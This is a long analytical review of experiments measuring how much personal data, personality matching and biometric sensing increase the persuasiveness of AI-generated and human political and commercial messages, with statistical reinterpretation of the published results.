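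This makes the comparison a flawed measure of a user model's value. Even without a profile, the AI had several minutes to get to know the person. In the formula r × s × E(K), the experiments measured how much the profile raised r above the level already reached through conversation. Suppose s is 3 points and the AI chooses among ten arguments. If conversation alone brings r to 0.3, the AI already gains about 1.4 points by fitting its case to the person. A profile that raises r to 0.39 adds about 0.4 points, close to the published estimate. Understanding the person would then be worth 1.8 points in total, more than four times the measured gain.

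The message counts are consistent with some overlap between the information in the profile and what participants said in conversation. In all 16 combinations of chat and strategy in the first study, participants wrote fewer messages when the AI had personal data, by about 0.3 on average. Perhaps the AI spent less time asking for people's reasons when it already had them. Or tailored replies may have put some people off, leading them to leave early, which they could do after two turns. If shorter conversations persuade less, personal data would add slightly more than 0.43 points in conversations of equal length.

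Results for two of the eight strategies suggest that today's models don't gain much from learning about a person during a conversation. Deep canvassing begins by drawing out the person's views and moral reframing by finding out their values, so both tailor the argument without any data in advance. They did 1.5 and 0.8 points worse than the basic prompt. Any benefit from tailoring was outweighed by other losses, perhaps because the models used turns to ask questions instead of presenting facts.

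Single messages avoid the problem because the AI cannot adapt to a reader who never replies. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 2,400 participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and the AI had personal data for half of them. The researchers used these messages to show that conversation is more persuasive, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5, but excluded the messages from their estimate of the gain from personalization. An estimate from so few readers would have been uncertain by about 1.4 points in either direction, but it would have been the only one in the study unaffected by adaptation during a conversation.

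The extra effect of conversation also sets a rough upper limit of three or four points on how much adapting during the conversation added, assuming the back-and-forth did no harm in other ways. The true figure is probably much lower, because a conversation also has room for far more facts than a 200-word message.

### Generic, customized and interactive messages

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University compared single messages and conversations in two experiments in May 2024. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views, on immigration with 1,862 Americans and on politics in the classroom with another 1,819. The researchers divided participants at random among two control groups and four kinds of persuasion:

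- a generic message;
- a message customized to the reader's demographics, party and ideology;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a six-turn motivational interview, a counseling technique in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

Most of the persuasive effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. Customized messages did no better than generic ones, direct argument in conversation did about as well as either, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The researchers had expected each approach on the list to beat the one before it.

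Neither the customized nor the generic single message could adapt to a reply, so adaptation by the generic AI cannot explain why customization failed here. The same is true of the earlier null result for GPT-4 messages written from demographic profiles. At least for demographic data, then, customization produced no large gain even when the generic AI could not converse. The same conclusion cannot be drawn for written reasons, because only the UK study used them and its estimate comes entirely from conversations.

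The conversations in the American experiments are weaker evidence about adaptation. GPT-4 received the person's background in both kinds of conversation, so there was no group in which it could adapt only to what the person said. It is also unclear why conversation had an advantage in the UK but not in the American experiments. The later models in the UK study may have made better use of the extra turns.

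Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences between approaches of about 1.5 points or more. The total effects were 2.5 to 4 points, so customization could have increased a message's effect by a third without the researchers noticing. A gain of 0.43 points would have been too small for them to detect.

Their analysis of the messages matters more for the ceiling reading. They had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence and then compared the summaries. Apart from the difference between liberal and conservative positions, the arguments were largely the same in every group. The researchers consider this a strength of the design because it let them compare styles of persuasion rather than stronger and weaker arguments. But it also means that GPT-4 seldom used a person's background to choose a different argument, so s was probably small for these messages. The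 experiments suggest that customizing the presentation achieves little, but they hardly test the effect of customizing the argument.

Argyle and colleagues suggest that repeated contact, or some piece of background information that is hard to obtain, might still make a difference.

### The limits of the profile and the reward model

The profile in the UK study contained much less than a company would have from years of somebody's messages and purchases. It had no personality measures, no record of behavior and nothing about how the person had responded to earlier arguments. It did include the person's own reasons for their view on the issue, which most such companies lack. Those reasons ought to be more useful for choosing an argument than age or party. But they are also what a few minutes of conversation would most easily reveal, so the most useful part of the profile was probably the part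 whose absence mattered least in the comparison group.

The reward model made the most sophisticated use of the profile, but it had little data to learn from. Judging by the published standard errors, people's final answers varied by about 16 points around what their starting views predicted. If the person-by-message variation is only one to three points, a single conversation provides very little information about it. The second chat of the first study covered 697 positions, with about 37 persuasive conversations for each, and the AI had personal data in only half of those conversations. A reward model can apply what it learns on one issue to others, and this one clearly learned which replies are better in general. Learning which replies are better for whom is much harder, because it requires comparing results across many small groups of people instead of averaging over everyone.

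The reward model also had a narrow range of replies to choose from, because every candidate came from the same model following the same strategy. In a conversation built on storytelling, the reward model could pick a better story for the person but could not switch to statistics. The researchers say its measured benefit is therefore probably a lower bound, and that a reward model choosing among replies to different prompts could do better.

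One of the eight prompts did let the AI switch, describing the main strategies and telling it to move between them according to which was most persuasive. Compared with the basic prompt, this one was 1.4 points more persuasive and the information prompt was 2.3 points more persuasive. The models did worse when they chose a strategy for each person than when they were told to give everybody facts. On the ceiling reading, this is because facts work best on nearly everyone. On the weak-model reading, some people would have responded better to something else, but the models couldn't tell which people they were.

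The ceiling reading predicts a small gain, but one would also expect a small gain from a thin profile, a reward model with little relevant data and a comparison group that could ask questions. The result therefore does not strongly favor either reading.

### Expert persuaders and a slower AI

The later contest with elite debaters shows how much an AI can achieve through sheer volume. In the attitude experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave every AI system the information prompt and did not vary personal data. After the AI had beaten the debaters, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practiced against the AI, learned how much they had changed each person's attitude, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised their average effect to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's.

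In the first round, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then limited the AI to replies close to the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the slower AI had almost as many turns as before, so the lead did not disappear because people stopped paying attention.

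People's ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their sense that it understood them fell by 7. That last rating might have fallen the most if the AI had owed its lead to reading people well. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the average number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

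However, shorter replies limit adaptation as well as information. An AI can answer three of a person's objections and add two new facts in 294 words, but in 50 words it has to choose among them. Some of the effect could therefore have been lost because the shorter replies dealt less fully with what the person had said.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion either. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, while the slower AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. The debaters may have compensated by choosing stronger claims, or claims that suited the person better. The second would be a sign of person-by-message variation that skilled humans can exploit, but the two possibilities can't be distinguished from the published results.

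The researchers also tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders varied with 14 traits of the listeners. Only two made a significant difference. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who were fairly favorable, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. When the researchers divided people by each trait in turn, the AI was significantly ahead in 45 of the 49 groups, by 3.3 to 9.0 points.

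For tailoring, the AI's consistent lead matters more than the variation in its size. A campaign that could send each voter either an AI or a human debater would gain almost nothing from knowing these traits, because it would send the AI to nearly everyone. This supports the ceiling reading, but only for the choice between an AI and a human. The researchers did not test whether different people respond to different arguments, and they examined 14 traits one at a time, while a rich user model would contain far more information.

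An AI that knew a person well might persuade them as much with three claims as a generic one does with 37. That would matter most where people will read only a sentence or two. Neither the UK conversations nor the contest with the debaters tested this possibility.

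## Experiments in which personal data helped

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment in favor of personalization. GPT-4 took part in short debates, writing only one or two sentences at each of three stages. With access to personal data, it was more persuasive than human opponents.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024 and held 600 debates on 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 and were randomly assigned a side to argue. Their opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant, argued the other side. In half of the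 debates, the opponent saw the participant's six personal details, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more convincing. After ten minutes of opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions, participants rated their agreement again.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human who didn't have such data (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the probability that an outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 40% of the people who debate a human end up above some level of agreement. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.21, which is a probability of 55%. That is a large effect, but it does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people.

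Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is the same result expressed as a probability. If one person debated GPT-4 with data, another debated a human without data, and the two were not equally persuaded, the odds that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent are 1.812 to 1. That is a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. It would be 50% if the opponents were equally persuasive.

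Both figures compare GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so they reflect both the switch from a human to GPT-4 and the addition of the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human, and adding the data raised them by another 48.7%. Together these give the 81.2% increase in the main result (1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.812). Neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

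The second step is the gain from personalization. The original article gave it a significant P value of 0.04 because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the P value at 0.07 and the interval at −2.9% to +127.6%. Salvi and colleagues now accept that this comparison cannot establish an advantage over GPT-4 without personal data. They attribute the lack of significance to the small number of debates, 150 in each group. That may be right, but a small true gain could also explain it.

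Other researchers had cited the experiment as evidence for personalization before the correction. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that GPT-4's advantage over humans "dropped significantly" without personal data, a claim the corrected figures do not support.

A rough conversion to a 100-point scale allows the gain to be compared with the results of other experiments. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further than a human did on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If log odds convert to points at a constant rate, the data added about 6 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 12.5. That interval includes both zero and the UK estimate of 0.43 points.

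Unlike in the UK conversations, participants in the debates spent ten minutes arguing against their opponent's position, whatever they believed themselves. In three of the four groups, they tended to end up more committed to the side they had argued, but not in the group that faced GPT-4 with data. An opponent could therefore do well in this experiment by offsetting the effect that participants' own arguments had on them, which is a somewhat different task from persuading someone in a chat.

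GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with or without the personal data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote about them, but they say the question is still open. If they are right, GPT-4 was tailoring its messages in a way that can exploit differences in which messages persuade which people. In the American experiments, by contrast, customized and generic messages made largely the same arguments.

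### Advertisements matched to personality

Two sets of studies from the same period matched messages to personality instead of demographics. Both used models that are long out of date, and neither measured attitude change.

Matz and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements for iPhones and sneakers, messages encouraging exercise, and speeches on climate action, each for people with a particular trait or set of moral values. Participants judged how persuasive the texts were, and in some studies they said how much they would pay or donate. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

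For the last study, Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements for each person's most extreme trait. This was the only study to compare personalized advertisements with generic ones instead of mismatched ones. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was significant.

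The generic advertisements were a weak baseline. ChatGPT wrote them from a one-line request for a short ad, and each participant saw one of five, chosen at random. The gain for the Rome trip is therefore over an average generic advertisement, not the best one. In the experiment on GPT-4's political messages, by contrast, the generic prompt told the model to write as an expert in persuasion.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky also relied on ratings, on a five-point scale, and had no generic advertisements. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ratings of real Facebook advertisements fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch with the reader's openness to experience. The drop was 0.03 points for versions rewritten by ChatGPT and 0.01 for those rewritten by GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result was not quite significant.

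Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 people to show what such small effects might mean for an election. They calculated that moving from a typical match to a perfect one would persuade 2,490 more of them. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale. Nobody in the studies reported changing their vote or opinion.

The same group later tested whether warnings would cancel the benefit of targeting. In three studies, Carrella and colleagues showed 666, 432 and 669 participants political advertisements that either matched or did not match their openness. Some of the matching advertisements had a pop-up warning that the text seemed to be written in a style tailored to the reader. Matching advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale than non-matching ones, and the pop-up lowered ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points.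 Matz and colleagues had found something similar when they told participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

Carrella and colleagues conclude that transparency rules may not protect people much. They also suggest that participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that an advertisement suited them. That would make sense if the ratings mainly measured how well the text suited a person's taste, since a warning that a text was written to suit you gives you no reason to think it doesn't.

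### Ratings, donations and changed minds

Simchon and colleagues defend their ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and measures of attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues report that critics object that a correlation across people does not show that the highest-rated messages are the most effective. In response, they cite a study of anti-vaping advertisements. Much later, participants who had seen the higher-rated advertisements were less inclined to vape.

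Even if the defenders are right about messages in general, personalization requires that a message somebody rates unusually highly, compared with their other ratings and with other people's ratings of it, also changes that person's mind unusually much. A correlation of 0.41 doesn't establish this. A rating splits into the same four parts as a persuasive effect, and general differences between people and between messages could produce that correlation on their own. Neither the meta-analysis nor the vaping study, as these researchers describe them, shows whether this happens.

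The two donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* allow a more direct check, because the same participants rated appeals and gave money. Each participant saw six short X-style posts from six cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Two posts fitted the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, two were generic, and two fitted someone with a different profile. In each pair, a human wrote one post and GPT-4.5 wrote the other.

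In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, and posts for the wrong profile raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, the average personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus and the average generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Posts for the wrong profile received 11.0%, so this time a bad match did not noticeably reduce donations. Participants saw all six posts at once, so the personalized ones may have taken money from the other charities instead of increasing the total.

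Posts that people rated more highly tended to receive more money, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38. But personalized posts were not rated significantly higher than generic ones, even in the second experiment, where they raised more money. Researchers who collected only ratings would have found no gain from personalization in either experiment, so ratings can miss a gain as well as exaggerate one.

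The gain in the second experiment may have come from the human writers, since GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments. In the first, the human writers were students and graduates with training in behavioral science. In the second, they were ordinary Americans who wrote for people with their own profile, thought about what would persuade them personally, and competed for $10 prizes. Each of them had detailed knowledge of at least one member of the group, themselves. The data on likes fit this explanation, since in both experiments tailoring increased likes for the human posts but not for GPT-4.5's.

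If this explanation is correct, a better user model produced a larger gain, as the weak-model reading predicts. However, the benefit of tailoring to donations did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. The second experiment also had new participants, and some of the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance.

### Replies on Reddit

One experiment measured changes of mind outside a survey, without the participants' knowledge. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their view with a delta symbol. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that did not disclose the use of AI. For the personalized replies, a language model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics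 from their last 100 posts and comments.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of their results, reports that 18.0% of personalized replies earned a delta, compared with 16.8% of generic ones. The researchers had 478 usable posts, divided among these two conditions and a third that imitated the forum's style. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the difference of 1.2 percentage points runs from about −7 to +10. Personalization raised the odds of a delta by about 9%, with an interval from −39% to +94%. The 48.7% gain in the debates falls well inside that interval, so the Reddit result is little evidence against it.

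Even for the generic replies, the model had the full text of the post, in which the person had explained the opinion and often the reasons for it. As in the UK conversations, the profile could add only what the person had not already explained. The researchers also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to, after those posts disappeared from the forum. If the replies affected whether people deleted their posts, the remaining groups may not be comparable, which could bias the results.

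The moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three main objections: the accounts were secretly automated, they made up identities, and the researchers had profiled people without their consent. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments that later became public included a claim about the writer's own identity or experience. Reddit's chief legal officer called the conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts.

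The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, and the lead researcher received a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*. The researchers decided not to publish the full results. The public comments are not labeled by experimental group, as Jaidka and Ahmed note, so outsiders can't use them to check the comparison between personalized and generic replies.

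### Heart rate and pupil size

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* and the debates, the persuader had a few fixed facts about people. *Sensed but Not Told* instead gave GPT-4 Turbo measurements of people's physical reactions, which change during a conversation. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size as they listened. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, it received the measurements after every reply. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

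Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, their attitudes also moved 0.57 points further toward its position on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07), or about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (1 to 18). That whole interval lies above the UK estimate. If this result really measures the value of the data, it conflicts with the null results, unlike the result from the debates.

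The comparison probably measures more than the effect of the measurements, because GPT-4 Turbo received them together with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. In the other condition, it received neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly every comparison when the model had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone and 3% when it had the data alone. The combination clearly changed the replies, but this does not show that the model inferred people's emotions correctly.

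One of the changes, asking fewer questions, could have made the chatbot more persuasive without any insight into the person. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question when it had the measurements, compared with 92% when it didn't. In the UK conversations, strategies that relied on getting people to talk did worse than plain instructions to persuade. A chatbot with no sensors might have done just as well if the researchers had told it to ask fewer questions and make more assertions. They could have tested this by giving the model the same instructions with another person's measurements.

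After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. There was no clear evidence that the effect on attitudes also shrank, although 24 people are too few to be sure. The disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could have lowered the ratings. Pop-up warnings, by contrast, barely affected ratings of advertisements. People may mind a machine that secretly reads their pulse more than one that uses their answers to a personality test.

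### Comparators and sample sizes

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, suggests that asking which kind of personalization helps most, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether personalization can help, since a persuader can always ignore the data. The next table gives the difference between personalized and generic versions wherever these experiments compared the two. Some of the intervals are converted from the published standardized effects.

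| Experiment | Personal data | Outcome | Personalized minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics | Agreement after a debate | Odds +49% (−3% to +128%) |
| Matz and colleagues, Rome trip | Personality | Stated willingness to pay | +$117 ($5 to $228) |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | Personality | Stated willingness to pay | +$5 (−$2 to $12) |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, first | Demographics | Share of bonus donated | Not significant |
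| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, second | Demographics | Share of bonus donated | +2.6 percentage points (0.7 to 4.6) |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Inferred demographics | Replies that earned a delta | +1.2 percentage points (about −7 to +10) |
| *Sensed but Not Told* | Heart rate and pupil size | Attitude, seven-point scale | +0.57 points (0.06 to 1.07) |

The type of data does not distinguish the experiments that found a benefit from those that did not. Salvi and colleagues found a benefit with six demographic facts, fewer than GPT-4 had in the experiment on political messages. Personality data worked better than no data for one of two products. Simchon and colleagues do cite a review of 702 tests of messages matched to people's motivations, which found an average correlation of 0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation. The UK gain is about 0.03 standard deviations. Psychological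 data might explain the gap, but so might comparisons with mismatched messages, if many of the tests used them.

The outcome measured does not explain much either. Tailored messages got higher ratings in the personality studies but not in the donation experiments, where they raised more money instead. Neither ratings nor donations consistently show larger gains from tailoring than questions about attitudes do.

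The choice of comparison explains more. The 81.2% rise in the debates is relative to humans. Compared with GPT-4 without personal data, the rise is 48.7% and not statistically significant. Simchon and colleagues compared good matches with worse ones. The generic advertisements for the Rome trip came from a minimal prompt, and the chatbot without body measurements had different instructions. Without these four comparisons, the main evidence that personalization works well would be the second donation experiment.

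Sample size accounts for much of the rest. By the conversion used above, the gain in the debates has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so an estimate had to reach 6.4 points to be significant. If the true gain were half a point, the experiment would almost always fail to detect it, and any significant positive estimate would be at least twelve times too large. Salvi and colleagues would have needed nearly 70,000 debates in each group to detect a gain of 0.43 points four times out of five. If the two experiments measured the same quantity, combining their estimates, weighted by precision, would raise the UK estimate only from 0.43 to about 0.44 points.

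Chance less easily explains the difference between the debates and the earlier null result for GPT-4's political messages. Their intervals overlap between −0.4 and +0.9 points, and both contain the UK estimate. But the two estimates, +6.0 and −1.4, are 7.4 points apart, about 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. If the rough conversion to points is right, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

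The difference may have to do with length. GPT-4 had about 200 words for each political message, which was enough to cover several arguments. In a debate it had at most six sentences, so knowing which argument to choose may have mattered more. Salvi and colleagues did not vary the length of GPT-4's replies, so they did not test this explanation.

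## Political campaigns: choosing whom to persuade and what to say

Campaigns use much of their data about voters to decide whom to contact at all. This kind of selection can pay off even when the same message works best on everyone, and it pays off more if a message would put some voters off. Suppose a campaign has one message about taxes and one about schools, and two voters would respond to them as follows, in points of support:

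| Voter | Tax message | Schools message |
|---|---|---|
| Eve | +8 | +6 |
| Frank | −2 | −4 |

Every g_ij is zero, so tailoring gains nothing, but Eve's general persuadability, a_i, is ten points higher than Frank's. A campaign that sends the tax message to both gains 6 points in total, and one that sends it only to Eve gains 8. If the second campaign uses the money it saved to reach another voter like Eve, it gains 16.

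Most of the experiments with language models could not have found a benefit from using data to choose whom to persuade, because the researchers tried to persuade everyone outside the control group. The experiments measured only how much the data helped in choosing what to say.

### Matching advertisements to measured responses

Some of the best evidence for tailoring in politics comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, Luke Hewitt, Adam Berinsky and David Rand. They tested advertisements on thousands of people to find out which would suit which voter, rather than asking a person or a language model to guess.

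The work had two phases, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first, more than 23,000 Americans took part in experiments about either President Biden's proposed immigration reform or universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A control group read basic information about the policy, and the other participants each watched one of many video ads. The researchers estimated how well each ad worked on people with a given trait, such as being a Democrat, and trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict the best ad for each person.

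In the second phase, the researchers tested the model's choices on more than 5,000 new people. Some saw the advertisement the model picked for them, some saw the one that had done best on average in the first phase, and some saw one chosen at random. New participants were essential because, with many advertisements and many groups, some pairings will look good in the first phase by luck, and a test on the same people would count that luck as success.

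Averaged over the two policies, the chosen advertisements were about 70% more persuasive than the best single one. The advantage appeared mainly on immigration, where tailored advertising was more than twice as persuasive as the best single advertisement, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In the UK conversations, personal data increased the persuasive effect by only about 5%. The gain in points depends on how persuasive the best single advertisement was. If it moved people by even 2 points on immigration, doubling its effect would add 2 more, several times the gain in the UK.

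This result is hard to reconcile with the strictest ceiling reading. On immigration, people differed in which advertisement moved them, and the model could exploit those differences in people it had never seen. On basic income, there were much smaller differences to exploit, at least with the advertisements available.

The researchers also varied how many traits the model used, from one to four, and found that one worked as well as several. Rand told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", by which he meant targeting on several traits at once. Perhaps a single trait, such as party, captures most of the variation that matters. But the model may also have had too little data to use more traits. If the researchers had divided 11,500 people evenly among 20 advertisements and a control group, each advertisement would have had about 550 viewers, or about 180 in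 each of three party groups. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for a group of 180 is typically off by about 1.9 points. Dividing that group further by gender, three age bands and three levels of ideology would leave about ten people in each subgroup, and the typical error would rise to nearly 8 points. Machine-learning methods can reduce this problem by combining similar subgroups, but they can't remove it. So the result doesn't establish that extra traits would also fail to help a model with far more data.

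In a second study, Tappin and colleagues used the same approach to decide which issue to raise with each person. They found no evidence that this beat sending everyone one well-tested advertisement, although it clearly beat sending untested advertisements. Choosing the issue for each voter gained less in this case than choosing an argument on a fixed issue, even though it might seem to offer more room for tailoring.

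A similar experiment during the 2020 election found larger effects but used a weaker comparison. Harukawa (2021), in *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, trained a model to choose which of the Trump campaign's advertisements attacking Joe Biden each person saw. Among unaligned people who had not yet voted, the model's choices raised the share with a negative view of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the share planning to vote for him by 7.1, compared with showing one of five advertisements at random. Showing everyone the most effective of the five would also have outperformed random assignment.

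### Guessing what will persuade

Tappin and colleagues trained their model on the responses of thousands of viewers. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, GPT-4 tailored messages using only a list of attributes and its general knowledge. Measured responses should give a higher r in the formula r × s × E(K) than guesses, which could explain why tailoring helped with the trained model but not with GPT-4.

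Tailoring also produced no detectable gain with a later model, GPT-4o. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, Behl and Zarbock (2025) asked 271 German speakers to make four political trade-offs, such as low taxes against a social safety net. GPT-4o turned each person's answers into a political profile and used it to write messages arguing against that person's views. On a nine-point scale, average agreement with the messages' positions was 3.05 for tailored messages, 3.22 for generic ones and 2.95 for messages written from an inverted profile. The gap between tailored and generic messages equals about 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale and could easily be due to chance. As in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, the result varied by issue. Tailored messages did slightly better than generic ones on banning extremist parties and on government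 debt, and worse on nuclear power and speed limits.

People are poor at predicting persuasion too. In a paper quoted in Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues report that political professionals and laypeople both do "barely better than chance" at predicting persuasive effects. Grow Progress sells message testing, so it has a reason to publicize this finding, but independent evidence supports it. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed tests of 617 campaign advertisements on more than 500,000 people and found it hard to tell in advance which would persuade. These forecasts concerned average effects, and predicting which advertisement will work unusually well on a particular person must be harder.

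Researchers who tested very fine targeting on climate policy expected it to work well there, because different groups prefer different policies. But according to the LSE Impact Blog (2025), the finely targeted messages were not uniquely powerful.

However, the studies differ in more than whether they measured or guessed. Tappin and colleagues chose among finished video advertisements, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote new text, so the advertisements may have differed more from one another than the generated messages did. A fair test would have a language model and a trained model assign the same advertisements to the same kinds of people.

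A campaign can only measure the effects of messages it has already written, and it needs thousands of people to do so. Rand points out that a company selling goods on Facebook can see who buys them, but campaigns rarely get reliable information about changes in people's attitudes or votes. A campaign can use surveys, as Tappin and colleagues did, but relying on them makes it hard to keep improving its choice of messages before the election.

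### Similar averages, different people

The main evidence that people respond alike comes from the 2016 presidential election. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 campaign advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, repeating the experiment weekly during the campaign (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, 2020). On average, the advertisements changed a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100.

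Large effects in opposite directions might have averaged out to a small one. Coppock and colleagues therefore compared candidates' advertisements with those of outside groups, attack advertisements with promotional ones, battleground states with other states, and Democrats with Republicans and independents. The effects were small in every case. Harukawa notes that campaigns therefore seem to have little to gain from targeting.

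Coppock makes a similar case about policy in *Persuasion in Parallel*. If information moves Democrats and Republicans in the same direction and by similar amounts, a campaign that knows only a voter's party has little reason to change its message. Tappin and colleagues' result on immigration seems to be an exception, though groups can move in the same direction even when an advertisement works better in some than in others.

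Individuals can respond differently even when group averages are similar. Suppose half the members of each party would move 8 points after a jobs ad and not at all after a health ad, and the other half would do the reverse. Both ads would then have an average effect of 4 points in both parties. A campaign that knew only people's party would gain nothing from tailoring, but one that could tell the two halves apart could double its average effect to 8 points by showing each person the ad that moves them.

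Researchers could look for hidden differences of this kind in the spread of people's answers. If an advertisement moves some people a lot and others not at all, its viewers' answers will usually be more spread out than the control group's. But this increase is hard to detect. Suppose the control group's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the advertisement's effects vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 points, unrelated to people's starting opinions. The viewers' answers would then have a standard deviation of about 25.5 points, and detecting that increase reliably would take about 20,000 people in each group. Even then, the extra spread might reflect that some people are easier to persuade in general, rather than that the message suited them in particular.

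The objection is therefore compatible with the weak-model reading but isn't evidence for it. For large differences to stay hidden, the traits that matter for persuasion would have to be spread almost evenly across every group that researchers have compared, and many values and beliefs are not. Each new comparison that finds similar responses makes large hidden differences somewhat less likely.

Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* found that differences between people were the largest source of variation, followed by differences between advertisements, and that both far exceeded the gain from personalization. That would favor choosing whom to target and writing good generic messages over tailoring messages to individuals. However, the comparison appears to rest on ratings of persuasiveness, and some people rate everything highly, so a campaign that selected the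 people who gave the highest ratings would not necessarily find the most persuadable voters.

### Opposite effects on turnout

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, studied an actual campaign. In 2020 the left-leaning organization Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It had first used predictive scores to narrow about 31 million registered voters to 2 million who might support either candidate, might or might not vote, and either paid little attention to politics or were unlikely to have a college degree. Acronym kept about 288,000 of them as a control group and showed the others an average of 754 advertisements each.

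The average effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. But turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whose scores leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those whose scores leaned toward Trump. Neither estimate is very precise (the standard errors are 0.2 and 0.3 points), but the difference between them is statistically significant (P = 0.036).

Aggarwal and colleagues had not planned to divide people by their Trump scores, but did so because party registration was missing for 72% of voters. They also compared voters by age, gender, race, party and the closeness of the 2016 result in their state. With so many comparisons, the difference by Trump score could be a false positive. But long before this study, researchers suspected that attacks on a candidate discourage that candidate's supporters.

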